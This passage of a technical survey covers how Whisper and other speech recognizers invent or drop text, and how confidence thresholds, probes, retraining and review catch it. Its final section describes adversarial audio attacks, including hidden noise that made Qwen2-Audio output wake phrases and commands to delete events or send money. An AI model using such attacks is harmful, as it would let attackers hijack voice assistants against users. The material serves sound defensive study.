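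Definitions matter too. Three studies ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 city sounds of up to four seconds each. They are *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

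| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The clip passes Whisper's filter, which uses two scores | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text remains after a filter that uses only the no-speech score | 76.08% |

Even the highest of these rates comes mostly from very short output. Wang and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so", and only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. None of these percentages measures how often Whisper adds a whole sentence to a real conversation.

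Rates for real speech vary just as widely. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 transcripts of clips from company conference calls. Annotators had marked invented text in 23.8% of them, including single words such as "was". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) searched 8,000 clips from the same collection of calls, but looked only for either runs of six or more repeated tokens or words where a speech detector found no voice. It kept 0.39% of the clips.

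### Removing silence before transcription

The check that needs the least computation runs before the recognizer. A voice activity detector is a small program that marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that the recognizer receives only those parts. Barański and colleagues tested two detectors on 80 sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They added other sounds before the speech, after it or both, and measured the WER.

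| Treatment | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Whisper's option to skip silences longer than 20 seconds | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and known invented phrases from the text | 17.1% |
| Silero detector plus text removal | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters, and even Silero is unreliable on unfamiliar noise. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for it on a collection of environmental sounds. A detector also can't stop Whisper from adding a sentence to a segment that does contain speech. If it misclassifies a faint voice as noise, those words will be missing from the transcript, and confidence scores don't reveal such gaps.

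### Whisper's built-in thresholds

Whisper computes three scores for each segment as it transcribes. One is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

The default threshold is −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. It can catch text where Whisper had no clear preference for most tokens. Fluent invented text with token probabilities around 0.8 scores about −0.2 and passes easily.

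The compression ratio is the length of the text divided by its length after compression. A phrase repeated fifty times compresses to little more than one copy, so a high ratio suggests that the recognizer is stuck in a loop. A speaker who actually repeats a phrase many times could trigger a false alarm. The ratio doesn't catch an invented sentence that appears only once, because such a sentence compresses like any other. Loops can also be rare, and annotators marked only 18 of the 3,611 conference-call transcripts as hallucinations with looping.

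When these scores suggest a poor transcript, Whisper transcribes the segment again, picking tokens more randomly on each new attempt. This can break a loop, but the user may not learn that anything went wrong.

The no-speech probability is the probability Whisper assigns to a special token that marks a segment without speech. Its default threshold is 0.6. As Aparin and colleagues explain, Whisper drops a segment only if this probability is above its threshold and the average log-probability is below −1.0. Suppose Whisper transcribes an idling engine as "thanks for watching", with a no-speech probability of 0.9 and an average log-probability of −0.3. Whisper keeps the text despite the high no-speech probability, because the average log-probability is above −1.0.

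Jasiński and colleagues trained a classifier on all three scores to find the hallucinations in the conference calls, but its F1 was only 23.6%. The scores reflect poor audio in general, which often causes ordinary misrecognitions rather than hallucinations.

Lowering the no-speech threshold can still help on recordings with long stretches of noise. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied this threshold alone to the medium-sized Whisper and lowered it from 0.6 to 0.4. Whisper then produced text for 13.1% of non-speech clips, down from 29.5%, but the filter wrongly removed 0.80% of audiobook utterances, up from 0.14%. This trade-off looks good for audiobooks, which contain clear, continuous speech, but hesitant speakers would probably lose more utterances. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 helped large-v3 only a little.

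Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run models on their own servers, offers none of Whisper's three thresholds. A team that moves from OpenAI's code to vLLM therefore has to rebuild these checks itself.

### Recurrent phrases and other text checks

Much of the text that Whisper invents for non-speech sounds is repetitive. In the large test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. The researchers trace many common phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data, which also explains credits such as "subtitles by the amara org community".

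They turned these outputs into a list of phrases to delete. To avoid deleting real speech, they included only phrases that occurred more than four times in the test and were unlikely in ordinary English according to a simple language model. The list includes "thanks for watching" but leaves out "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people say it so often. Invented instances of "thank you" therefore stay in the transcript. Optionally, a second program can align a listed phrase with the audio and check for sounds that match poorly or have implausible durations.

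The list does much better on speech with added noise than on real conversations. On the conference calls, checking whether a transcript contained a known phrase gave an AUROC of 0.538, which is close to chance. Characters per second did better, at 0.682, since a recognizer that invents text often produces more than anyone could say in the time. Combining such measurements gave an F1 of 37.7%. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a large language model, reached 32.8% when Jasiński and colleagues gave it the transcripts without the correct text.

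### Finding missing words

A program can find a long gap in a transcript by comparing the times of the words with the output of a voice activity detector. When "not painful, just a bit gritty" became "painful", for instance, a detector should have marked a second or more of speech after "painful" with no words in the transcript. The missing "not" is harder to find because it lasts only a fraction of a second, and the program may assign that time to the next word.

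A trained deletion predictor estimates the probability that a word is missing at each gap in the transcript. A transcript of $n$ words has $n+1$ gaps, counting the beginning and the end. Suppose the reference transcript is "you should not take more than two" and the recognizer leaves out "not". The alignment used for the WER labels the gap between "should" and "take" 1 and the other gaps 0. With the same kind of training as a confidence module, a small network can learn to predict these labels from the words on either side of each gap and the encoder's vectors for the audio at that point.

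The predictor needs the audio because "you should take" is as grammatical as "you should not take". Nearly all places are labeled 0, so a team should judge the predictor by its precision and recall for the missing words. A second recognizer can also catch a missing word, unless it drops the same one.

The effort worth spending on missing words depends on the recognizer. *Too Good to Be True* compared Whisper with CTC and transducer recognizers on noisy recordings that speech-enhancement software had cleaned up. Whisper left out the fewest words and, in the noisier recordings, inserted the most.

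### Reading and changing the recognizer's activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Jasiński and colleagues trained one to detect hallucinations from the vectors that Whisper's decoder produces while generating a transcript. On held-out conference-call clips it had an AUROC of 0.85 and an F1 of 62.1%, far better than Whisper's three scores or the text measurements. It found about two thirds of the transcripts with hallucinations, and 58% of the transcripts it flagged had them.

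Combining the probe with a text classifier gave an F1 of 68.3%, but the classifier needs the reference transcript, so the combination can't serve as a safeguard. The probe, the text classifier and a language model all missed 12% of the hallucinations, nearly all of them single words such as "the".

Aparin and colleagues put their probes on the encoder, which processes the sound before Whisper produces any text. They trained the probes to predict which non-speech clips would pass Whisper's filter. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.80 across the encoder's layers, and deeper layers did better. The training clips were recordings of noise, so there is little reason to expect these probes to detect an invented sentence after real speech.

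The researchers then used what the probes had learned to change Whisper's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a long list of features of which only a few are active, gave them a list $z$ for each moment. They picked the ten features that best predicted passing the filter and shifted each one in the opposite direction:

$$z' = z + \alpha \, s \odot \bar{z}$$

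Here $\bar{z}$ holds the average size of each feature, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The entries of $s$ are 1 or −1 for the ten features and 0 for the others. The autoencoder turns $z'$ back into an activation vector, and Whisper continues from there.

| Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips that pass the filter | WER, clean audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks | Character error rate, Chinese |
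|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Steering the last encoder layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
| Steering layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

Steering only the last layer achieves almost all of the drop from 86.88% to 27.33%, with much less damage to English transcription. Neither version is usable for Chinese, and Aparin and colleagues attribute part of the damage there to the autoencoder, which probably had no Chinese speech in its training data.

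The 86.88% is also more than twice the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found for the same recognizer in 2025. The two studies used different clips. Barański and colleagues counted words in the output, while Aparin and colleagues counted clips that passed the filter. So the 27.33% for steered Whisper can't be compared with the 40.3% for unchanged Whisper, or with the 1.4% for interviews, which contained speech.

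Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead change the decoder's activations. They remove the part of each activation vector that distinguishes non-speech clips with invented text from those without, but only when Whisper's no-speech probability is at least 0.05. On UrbanSound8K, the share of clips with text fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. But on clean audiobook speech, the filter then discarded 2.86% of utterances, and WER rose from 4.06% to 6.17%.

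A voice activity detector was the better choice in the paper's comparison. WhisperX, which runs a detector before Whisper, left text in 5.24% of non-speech clips on average, compared with 4.09% for the decoder method, but its WER on the clean audiobooks was only 2.67% and it discarded none of the utterances.

### Where the transcript loses its link to the sound

In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a recognizer that keeps the text tied to the audio. They skipped one encoder block at a time in two English recognizers from NVIDIA, one CTC and one transducer, and counted the transcripts that diverged from the reference. In nearly all cases, this meant that the transcript and the reference shared no sequence of four words.

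Skipping a block in the middle of the encoder raised the share of diverging transcripts by at most 8.5 percentage points, while skipping the last block raised it by 94 to 99 points for the CTC recognizer and 42 to 88 points for the transducer. These recognizers therefore need the final stage of the encoder to produce text that matches the speech.

This doesn't show that hallucinations start there. A language model judged 354 transcripts from the altered recognizers and found no fluent invented text. Without its last block, the CTC recognizer mostly produced garbled fragments, and the transducer mostly repeated itself in loops. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing the link to the sound is necessary but not sufficient for a hallucination.

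The researchers studied only two recognizers from one toolkit, neither of which uses Whisper's design, and no person checked the language model's judgments. The study also gives a reason to distrust hallucination rates from simple rules. Before the researchers altered anything, their rule flagged 301 transcripts, and the language model confirmed only 9 as fluent inventions. Most of the others were ordinary errors in short sentences.

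### Training a recognizer to stay silent

The most demanding remedy is to retrain the recognizer on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Wang and colleagues did this for Whisper large-v3 with 105 hours of noise and music. When they retrained the whole decoder, it wrote text for only 0.01% of the UrbanSound8K clips, but its WER on audiobooks rose to 100%. Retraining only the three decoder components that contributed most to the invented text reduced the share of clips with such text from 99.97% to 15.51% and raised the WER on clean audiobooks by 0.07 points.

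Tests on audiobooks may not reveal all the speech that a recognizer deletes after training on non-speech audio. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added such audio to its training data. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of recordings in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. A comparison on non-speech sounds alone would have favored the Malay version, even though it deletes more speech.

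Zolkepli's solution is to train on both noise with an empty transcript and spoken versions of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". He collected these phrases and generated the audio with a speech synthesizer. He then retrained Whisper in 33 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the training data included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

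His best version recovered 82.7% of the phrases and wrote words for only one of 42 recordings of room tone. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech that he had selected because they made a recognizer fail. The test phrases were also synthetic, so it is not yet known how much of the improvement carries over to human speakers.

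## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

A threshold is the score below which a system holds a transcript back. One that works for one recognizer can fail badly for another. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran nine recognizers on the same 90 English recordings and looked for the word-confidence threshold with the highest F1. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI, 0.94 for Google and 0.70 for Whisper, though Whisper's varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.22.

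These thresholds were also better than any a user could set, because the researchers chose each one using the reference transcript. Even so, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, depending on the recognizer, and the flags caught only 36% to 64% of the wrong words.

### Pricing the two mistakes

A team therefore has to find its own threshold, starting with recordings that match the actual use in microphones, rooms, speakers and vocabulary. Jia and Van hamme's module was much better calibrated on volunteers' recordings after training on similar recordings. People transcribe the team's recordings and mark each recognizer transcript that contains a serious error.

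The team then sorts the transcripts by score and works out two quantities for each possible threshold $t$. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with scanned documents, calls them coverage and selective risk. With $c$ as the score, they are

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c \ge t) \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(t) = P(\text{serious error} \mid c \ge t)$$

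Coverage is the share of transcripts that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted transcripts that contain a serious error. Neither number is very useful alone, because a system can reach a very low risk by accepting almost nothing.

To choose a point on the curve, the team has to say how many needless checks it would put up with to avoid one missed error. In this invented example with 1,000 utterances, the cost is counted in reviews:

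| Accepted | Serious errors let through | Sent to review | Cost if an error equals 20 reviews | Cost if an error equals 3 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 200 | 16 × 20 + 200 = 520 | 16 × 3 + 200 = 248 |
| 900 | 36 | 100 | 36 × 20 + 100 = 820 | 36 × 3 + 100 = 208 |

Accepting 800 transcripts without review instead of 900 takes 100 extra reviews and stops 20 errors, or 5 reviews per error. The two thresholds are therefore equally good if an error is as bad as 5 extra reviews. A hospital that considers a wrong dose as bad as 20 extra reviews should accept 800, while a lecture archive that considers an error as bad as 3 should accept 900.

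At the looser threshold, only 4% of all accepted transcripts have a serious error, but 20% of the 100 transcripts between the two thresholds do. The choice of threshold should be based on the second figure. In general, a transcript should be reviewed when its chance of a serious error is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. That ratio is 5% for the hospital and 33% for the archive. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this way of weighing errors against rejections to work by Chow in 1970.

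The curve is only an estimate. With 16 errors in 800 accepted transcripts, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.2%. A threshold chosen because it did well on one sample will also tend to do slightly worse on other recordings, so the team should test it once on recordings that weren't used to choose it, preferably from other speakers.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. This average can hide what happens at a single threshold. *Grounded in Sound* (2026) describes a recognizer trained to insert fewer unspoken words. With utterances ranked by mean token log-probability, the area for WER fell by between 8.5% and 10.8% in all four test settings. But at 80% coverage on one set of meeting recordings, the difference in WER was small enough to be due to chance.

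The team should also check the threshold regularly, because microphones, speakers and the recognizer change. A rise in the share of flagged transcripts is an early sign of trouble, and the team can measure it without labels. The team should also review a random sample of accepted transcripts to find errors that weren't flagged. At a risk of 2%, it would expect about 10 serious errors in 500 accepted transcripts, and finding 20 would be good reason to collect new labels and redo the curve.

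### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee, whatever the recognizer and however badly calibrated its scores are. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, survey the method. A team that wants to flag at least 90% of the transcripts with serious errors could use it like this:

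1. From a labelled sample, keep the transcripts with serious errors. Say there are $n = 99$.
2. Sort their confidence scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the share of errors the team is willing to miss. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th score.
4. Flag every new transcript with a score at or below that value.

To see why this works, imagine the next faulty transcript sorted in among the 99. If it comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. The chance that it lands in the first 90 is 90%, and in those positions the system flags it. When no two scores are equal, the guarantee is

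$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(\text{flag} \mid \text{serious error}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

so the system flags between 90% and 91% of faulty transcripts.

This is an average over many possible samples and recordings, so it doesn't apply to any particular recording. A system could meet it by flagging 98% of the errors for one accent and 60% for another. It also doesn't limit false alarms. A system that used a random number instead of the confidence score could meet it by flagging 90% of all transcripts, good or bad. If 5% of transcripts have serious errors, the team has to label about 2,000 transcripts to find 99 with serious errors.

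A related method, conformal risk control, limits an average loss instead. If the loss is 1 whenever the system accepts a transcript with a serious error, and 0 otherwise, the method counts the accepted transcripts with serious errors in the sample and adds one for the unknown next recording. In the earlier example, accepting 800 transcripts gives $(16+1)/(1000+1) = 1.7\%$, which meets a limit of 2%, while accepting 900 gives 3.7%, which does not. The limit applies to accepted transcripts with serious errors as a share of all recordings, including those sent to review.

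Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration recordings and the new one together would not change the probability of the data. A team that calibrates in a quiet office and then moves to an emergency room violates this condition. Campos and colleagues give a bound for such cases, which weakens as the new recordings become less like the calibration recordings. If the two kinds of recording have nothing in common, the bound falls below zero and there is no guarantee.

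An attacker can cause that worst case deliberately. An attack that raises the recognizer's confidence in the wrong text puts the faulty transcript last every time, so a system with a guarantee of 90% may catch none of them. Adding altered recordings to the calibration sample helps only against attackers who use the same methods.

### Blanking a doubtful word

Once the system has flagged something, the team has four main options:

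| Action | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the word | Some correct words | The reader needs the missing word |
| Ask the speaker | Interruptions and repeated words | The speaker has gone, or repeats the words no more clearly |
| Use a second recognizer | Computation, and many good transcripts if both have to agree | Both recognizers make the same mistake |
| Send it to a person | Working time and delay | The person overlooks the error |

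Blanking requires nobody's time. WER discourages it, however, because a blank in place of a wrong word still counts as an error. Huang and colleagues, who gave Whisper a placeholder for unclear speech, therefore designed the reliability-aware score, or RAS, which treats a blank as less bad than a wrong word:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{C - g}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of correct words and $N$ the number of words in the reference transcript. The penalty $g$ adds 1 for each ordinary error and a smaller amount, $\alpha$, for each word that a blank covers. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in conformal calibration.)

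To set $\alpha$, the researchers ran a listening test with medical recordings and noisy meetings. The 42 participants saw the correct text and two transcripts, one with ordinary errors and one with blanks in their place, and picked the more reliable transcript. The value that best fitted their 980 judgements was 0.506, so a blank counts as about half an error. But the researchers used the correct text to place the blanks and covered only a few correct words. People may tolerate blanks less when a recognizer puts them in the wrong places.

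If the recognizer writes "ten" for "two" in the ten-word sentence "you should not take more than two tablets a day", the RAS is 0.80. Blanking "ten" raises it to 0.85, but then blanking the correct word "than" as well lowers it to 0.70. Blanking a correct word therefore lowers the score three times as much as blanking a wrong one raises it. Under the formula, blanking a single word raises the expected RAS only if the word's chance of being wrong is above $(1+\alpha)/2$, or 75%.

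That is far too lenient for a prescription. A hospital that considers one error as bad as 20 reviews wants to stop any word with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. With the earlier probabilities of 0.52 for "fifteen" and 0.45 for "fifty", a recognizer that maximizes RAS prints "fifteen". No choice of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 fixes this, because the limit never drops below 50%. RAS is useful for comparing recognizers that can abstain, but it is unsuitable for setting a threshold where a wrong word is dangerous.

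Huang and colleagues trained Whisper-Tiny to use the placeholder in two stages. They first trained it on its own transcripts with the errors blanked out, then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs with a high RAS.

| | Audiobooks | Mixed Mandarin and English |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Blanking words below a confidence threshold | 0.865 | −0.065 |
| Trained to use blanks | 0.881 | 0.479 |
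| Blanking every error, using the reference transcript | 0.903 | 0.377 |

A plain confidence threshold hardly helped. Blanks account for only part of the large gain on mixed speech, since the share of correct words also rose from 58.7% to 73.9%. The trained recognizer did better than blanking every wrong word and no correct ones in the original transcripts, so it must have become better at recognizing the speech.

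A system can also reject a whole recording, but instructing an audio language model to do this is unreliable. *SURE-Voice* (2026) instructed three models to abstain unless they heard clear speech from one main speaker. Two rejected too many good recordings, and the third mostly failed to follow the instruction. Adding a separate gate in front of Qwen2-Audio raised the share of unsuitable recordings handled correctly from 1.4% to 91.4%. The gate made most of its mistakes on sounds similar to speech, such as crying babies and laughter.

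### Asking the speaker

When the speaker is still present, asking them a question can recover words that no analysis of the recording could. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that asks the speaker to repeat only the doubtful part, for example by asking what they said between two quoted words. A language model then inserts the repeated words into the gap and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged.

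Ordinary confidence scores are a poor guide to when to ask a speaker to repeat something, because some errors recur even when the repetition is clear. For example, a recognizer that confuses two words with the same sound will probably do so again. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict which errors a cleaner recording would remove. To create the training labels, they ran the same recognizer on distant and close microphone recordings of the same speech and compared the transcripts.

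For each token $j$, the network estimates the probability $e_j$ of a repairable error, the probability $d_j$ that this error is a deletion, and the number $\ell_j$ of words missing before the token. The expected number of errors that a repetition would repair is

$$m_j = e_j \,[(1 - d_j) + d_j \ell_j]$$

With $e_j = 0.6$, $d_j = 0.5$ and $\ell_j = 2$, this is 0.9. Because the estimate includes missing words, the system can ask about a gap that word confidence would never flag. Each interruption carries a fixed penalty, plus a smaller one for each repeated word. Asking is worthwhile when the expected repairs over a stretch of words exceed the total penalty.

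On distant recordings of meetings, the network found 32.5% of the incorrect tokens at a threshold where 70% of its flags were correct. The best of the other methods, an estimator by Qiu and colleagues, found 25.3%. But on one of the two sets of dinner party recordings, the network did slightly worse than plain entropy by this measure.

The questions removed a fair share of the errors, but few speakers would accept being interrupted so often. Parashar and colleagues measure the burden as the number of interruptions per minute plus 0.05 for each repeated word. At a burden of 6, the system removed 16% of the word errors in the meetings when the "reply" was the speaker's own close microphone recording, and 23% when it was synthetic speech. A burden of 6 could mean a question every twelve seconds and twenty repeated words a minute. A language model that chose among the recognizer's five best transcripts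 removed 6% without asking anything, and the system needed a burden of about 2 to beat that. No real person answered the questions, and real speakers might rephrase what they said or forget what they were going to say next.

A voice assistant with a fixed list of commands can ask much simpler questions. Den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use conformal calibration to produce a short list of commands that contains the intended one with, say, 99% probability. If the list has one command, the assistant carries it out. If it has a few, the assistant asks which one the user meant. If it exceeds a set limit (they advise at most seven), the assistant asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person. For spoken commands, the calibration examples should be the recognizer's own transcripts, or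 the 99% figure won't account for recognition errors.

### Requiring two recognizers to agree

The April 2026 study of children's speech by Lathouwers and colleagues shows how many good transcripts are lost by requiring models to agree. They tested the strict rule described earlier, which requires two versions of Whisper to agree, and a looser rule that used only a medium-sized version fine-tuned on children's speech. For dialogue, where there is no text to match, they used GPT-5 to check the transcript for anything odd.

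| | Accepted, further-trained Whisper only | With an error | Accepted, both agree | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch reading | 42.1% | 2.8% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| English reading | 65.9% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 1.6% |
| Dutch dialogue | 79.4% | 11.1% | 40.5% | 2.6% |
| English dialogue | 51.4% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

Counting the extra reviews needed to stop one faulty transcript shows where requiring agreement is worthwhile. In the Dutch dialogue, with 578 test utterances, requiring agreement would send about 225 more utterances to review and stop about 45 faulty ones, or one for every 5 extra reviews. In the Dutch reading, with 1,551 utterances, it would take about 21 extra reviews to stop one faulty transcript, because matching the text has already removed most of the errors.

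Instead of using a second recognizer, a team can send flagged transcripts to a language model for correction. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024) sends the model only low-confidence sentences, since correcting everything may introduce errors into good ones. Another version lets the model change only words whose confidence falls below the threshold. The model still works only from text, so it can choose the wrong dose.

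### Sending it to a person

The pricing example assumes that a reviewer always finds the error. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with 36 people, who corrected three German transcripts with a WER of about 6% while listening to the recordings. Each person worked once with no words underlined, once with about 4% underlined as doubtful, and once with 13% to 21% underlined.

Participants removed 47% of the errors with no underlining, 48% with a little and 45% with a lot, differences that could easily be due to chance. With a little underlining, they were more likely to change the underlined errors than the others, so it did direct their attention. It may also have drawn attention away from errors that weren't underlined, which would explain why the total stayed about the same. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, 10 found it irritating and 7 said they had come to ignore it.

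The participants also rated the transcripts between 5.4 and 5.9 out of 7 after leaving about half the errors uncorrected. This result fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that readable errors make reviewers less vigilant, but neither study compared readable errors with garbled ones.

The test was harder than most editing because people had to work at the speed of the recording and could not replay it. By comparison, the professional transcriptionists in the 2018 study of dictated notes removed nearly all the errors. Kuhn and colleagues think highlights would not help editors with more time either, but they didn't test that.

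If reviewers miss half the errors, the 100 extra reviews in the example with 1,000 utterances would stop 10 serious errors instead of 20, and the stricter threshold would be worthwhile only if stopping one serious error justified more than 10 reviews. A team can measure its reviewers' miss rate by giving them transcripts with known errors, and should account for that rate when it sets the threshold.

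### Speakers whom the threshold rejects more often

A single threshold can treat groups of speakers unequally even if the score works equally well for all of them. Suppose that 10% of group A's transcripts and 20% of group B's contain an error, and that the system flags 80% of the faulty transcripts and 10% of the good ones in both groups. It then flags 17% of A's transcripts and 24% of B's. Among the transcripts it accepts, 2.4% of A's and 5.3% of B's are faulty. Speakers in group B have to repeat themselves more often and still end up with more errors. A stricter threshold for B would reduce those errors but flag even more of its transcripts.

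Error rates do differ between groups of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that the medium-sized Whisper model had a WER of 12.4% for Black speakers in the United States, 9.9% for white speakers and 3.8% for Asian speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers was larger than the estimated uncertainty for eight of nine recognizers, but that uncertainty was calculated by resampling utterances, which understates it if a group has few speakers. A measured gap may also reflect an unbalanced sample. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives this explanation for a result from the same collection of recordings, in which people aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than every other age group, on the grounds that there is no sensible reason for such a difference.

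None of these studies measures how often a confidence threshold rejects transcripts from each accent or age group. The closest figures come from *VoxSafeBench* (2026), which automatically discarded synthetic recordings when Whisper's WER exceeded 5%. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. However, these figures compare different languages, and the filter relied on knowing the correct text rather than on a confidence score. Parashar and colleagues warn that their system may interrupt speakers with less common accents more often, but they haven't measured this.

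The evidence on age is also indirect. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted a transcript only if it matched the text the child was reading. This rule accepted 42.0% of clean recordings from children aged 7 to 11 but only 18.1% of noisy recordings from third-graders still learning to read. The two sets differ in noise, age and reading skill. The rule also rejects an accurate transcript whenever the child misreads the text, so it favours good readers. A teacher looking for reading mistakes would have to check the rejected recordings.

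The same score can also indicate a different chance of error for different groups. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports unequal calibration in three other speech tasks, including speaker verification, where scores were clearly worse calibrated for accents that were rare in the data. Recalibrating each group separately greatly reduced the gaps in one task, voice disorder detection. But when some groups have more errors to begin with, an imperfect score can't both be calibrated within every group and give all groups equal error rates at every threshold.

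Conformal calibration with a separate threshold for each group can guarantee that the system flags the same share of errors in every group. The team needs enough labelled errors from each group and has to know which group a speaker belongs to. A telephone service may not have that information.

Holding back more transcripts does not by itself fix accuracy gaps between groups of speakers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the accepted cases fell. With models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. If this carries over to speech, improving the recognizer for disadvantaged speakers would help them more than any change to the threshold.

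## What deliberately altered audio does to the transcript and its scores

Unlike ordinary noise, deliberate changes to a recording can be designed to make the recognizer produce a chosen error and, to some extent, a chosen confidence score. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared noise with deliberate changes on 75 audiobook recordings. White noise as strong as the speech raised the WER of the large version of Whisper from 1.6% to 32.6%. A change computed to cause errors raised it to 34.1% with only a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech. For a much smaller version, the WER rose from 3.4% to 77.9% with the noise and 80.4% with the computed change.

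*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) treats added noise as acceptable when the speech is 20 decibels stronger and as imperceptible when it is about 30 to 40 decibels stronger. A ratio of ten thousand to one is 40 decibels, so few people would notice noise at that level.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the sentence the recognizer should return. Olivier and Raj picked "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and counted an attack as successful only if Whisper returned exactly that. The attack worked on all 17 recordings for one version of Whisper and on 9 to 16 of them for the others. The multilingual versions were harder to attack, and attacking the largest one required changes only 26.6 decibels weaker than the speech on average, which a careful listener might notice.

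An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because almost any wrong text will do, and it is enough to get hateful speech past a filter that checks transcripts. One way to cause errors is to attack language identification, which multilingual Whisper performs before it transcribes. When Olivier and Raj made the medium-sized version mistake Armenian or Lithuanian for another language, its WER rose above 100%.

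An attacker may also want no text at all, for example to keep speech out of captions or a searchable archive.

To score an untargeted attack, researchers compare the transcript with what the speaker said, so a high WER means a strong attack. For a targeted attack, they compare it with the attacker's sentence instead, so a low WER means a strong attack. *Imperio* (2019) counts an attack as successful only if the WER against the attacker's sentence is 0%.

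### What the attacker knows and how the sound arrives

With full access, the attacker has a copy of the recognizer and can compute how each tiny change in the sound affects the output. Anyone can have this access to Whisper, because OpenAI published it. Targeted attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every recognizer tested in *DistriBlock* (2023). Olivier and Raj needed about 25 minutes to prepare each altered recording with the medium-sized Whisper, so the attack is practical for an uploaded file but not for live speech.

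An attacker with query access can only submit recordings and see the output. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (2018) reports a trial-and-error search on two older recognizers. The resulting transcripts were on average 1.0 words away from the attacker's phrase for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi. A similar type of search did much less damage in the *DistriBlock* tests, where the WER stayed below 50%.

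In a transfer attack, someone alters audio to fool a public recognizer, then uses it against another one that they can't inspect. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* that such audio is often much less effective against the second recognizer because it exploits details of the first.

The sound may also have to travel through the air, where the loudspeaker, the room's echo and the microphone can distort the attacker's change enough to destroy it. *Imperio* tested playback in several rooms, including cases with no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played noise they had prepared for playback from a laptop and recorded it with a phone. The audio language model Qwen2-Audio returned the phrase "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs, although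 nobody had spoken. Without that preparation, the attack failed every time. When the researchers fed the sound in directly, the model also returned commands to delete calendar events and send money. These tests needed full access to the model, and no assistant was connected to carry out the commands.

### Two arguments about confidence

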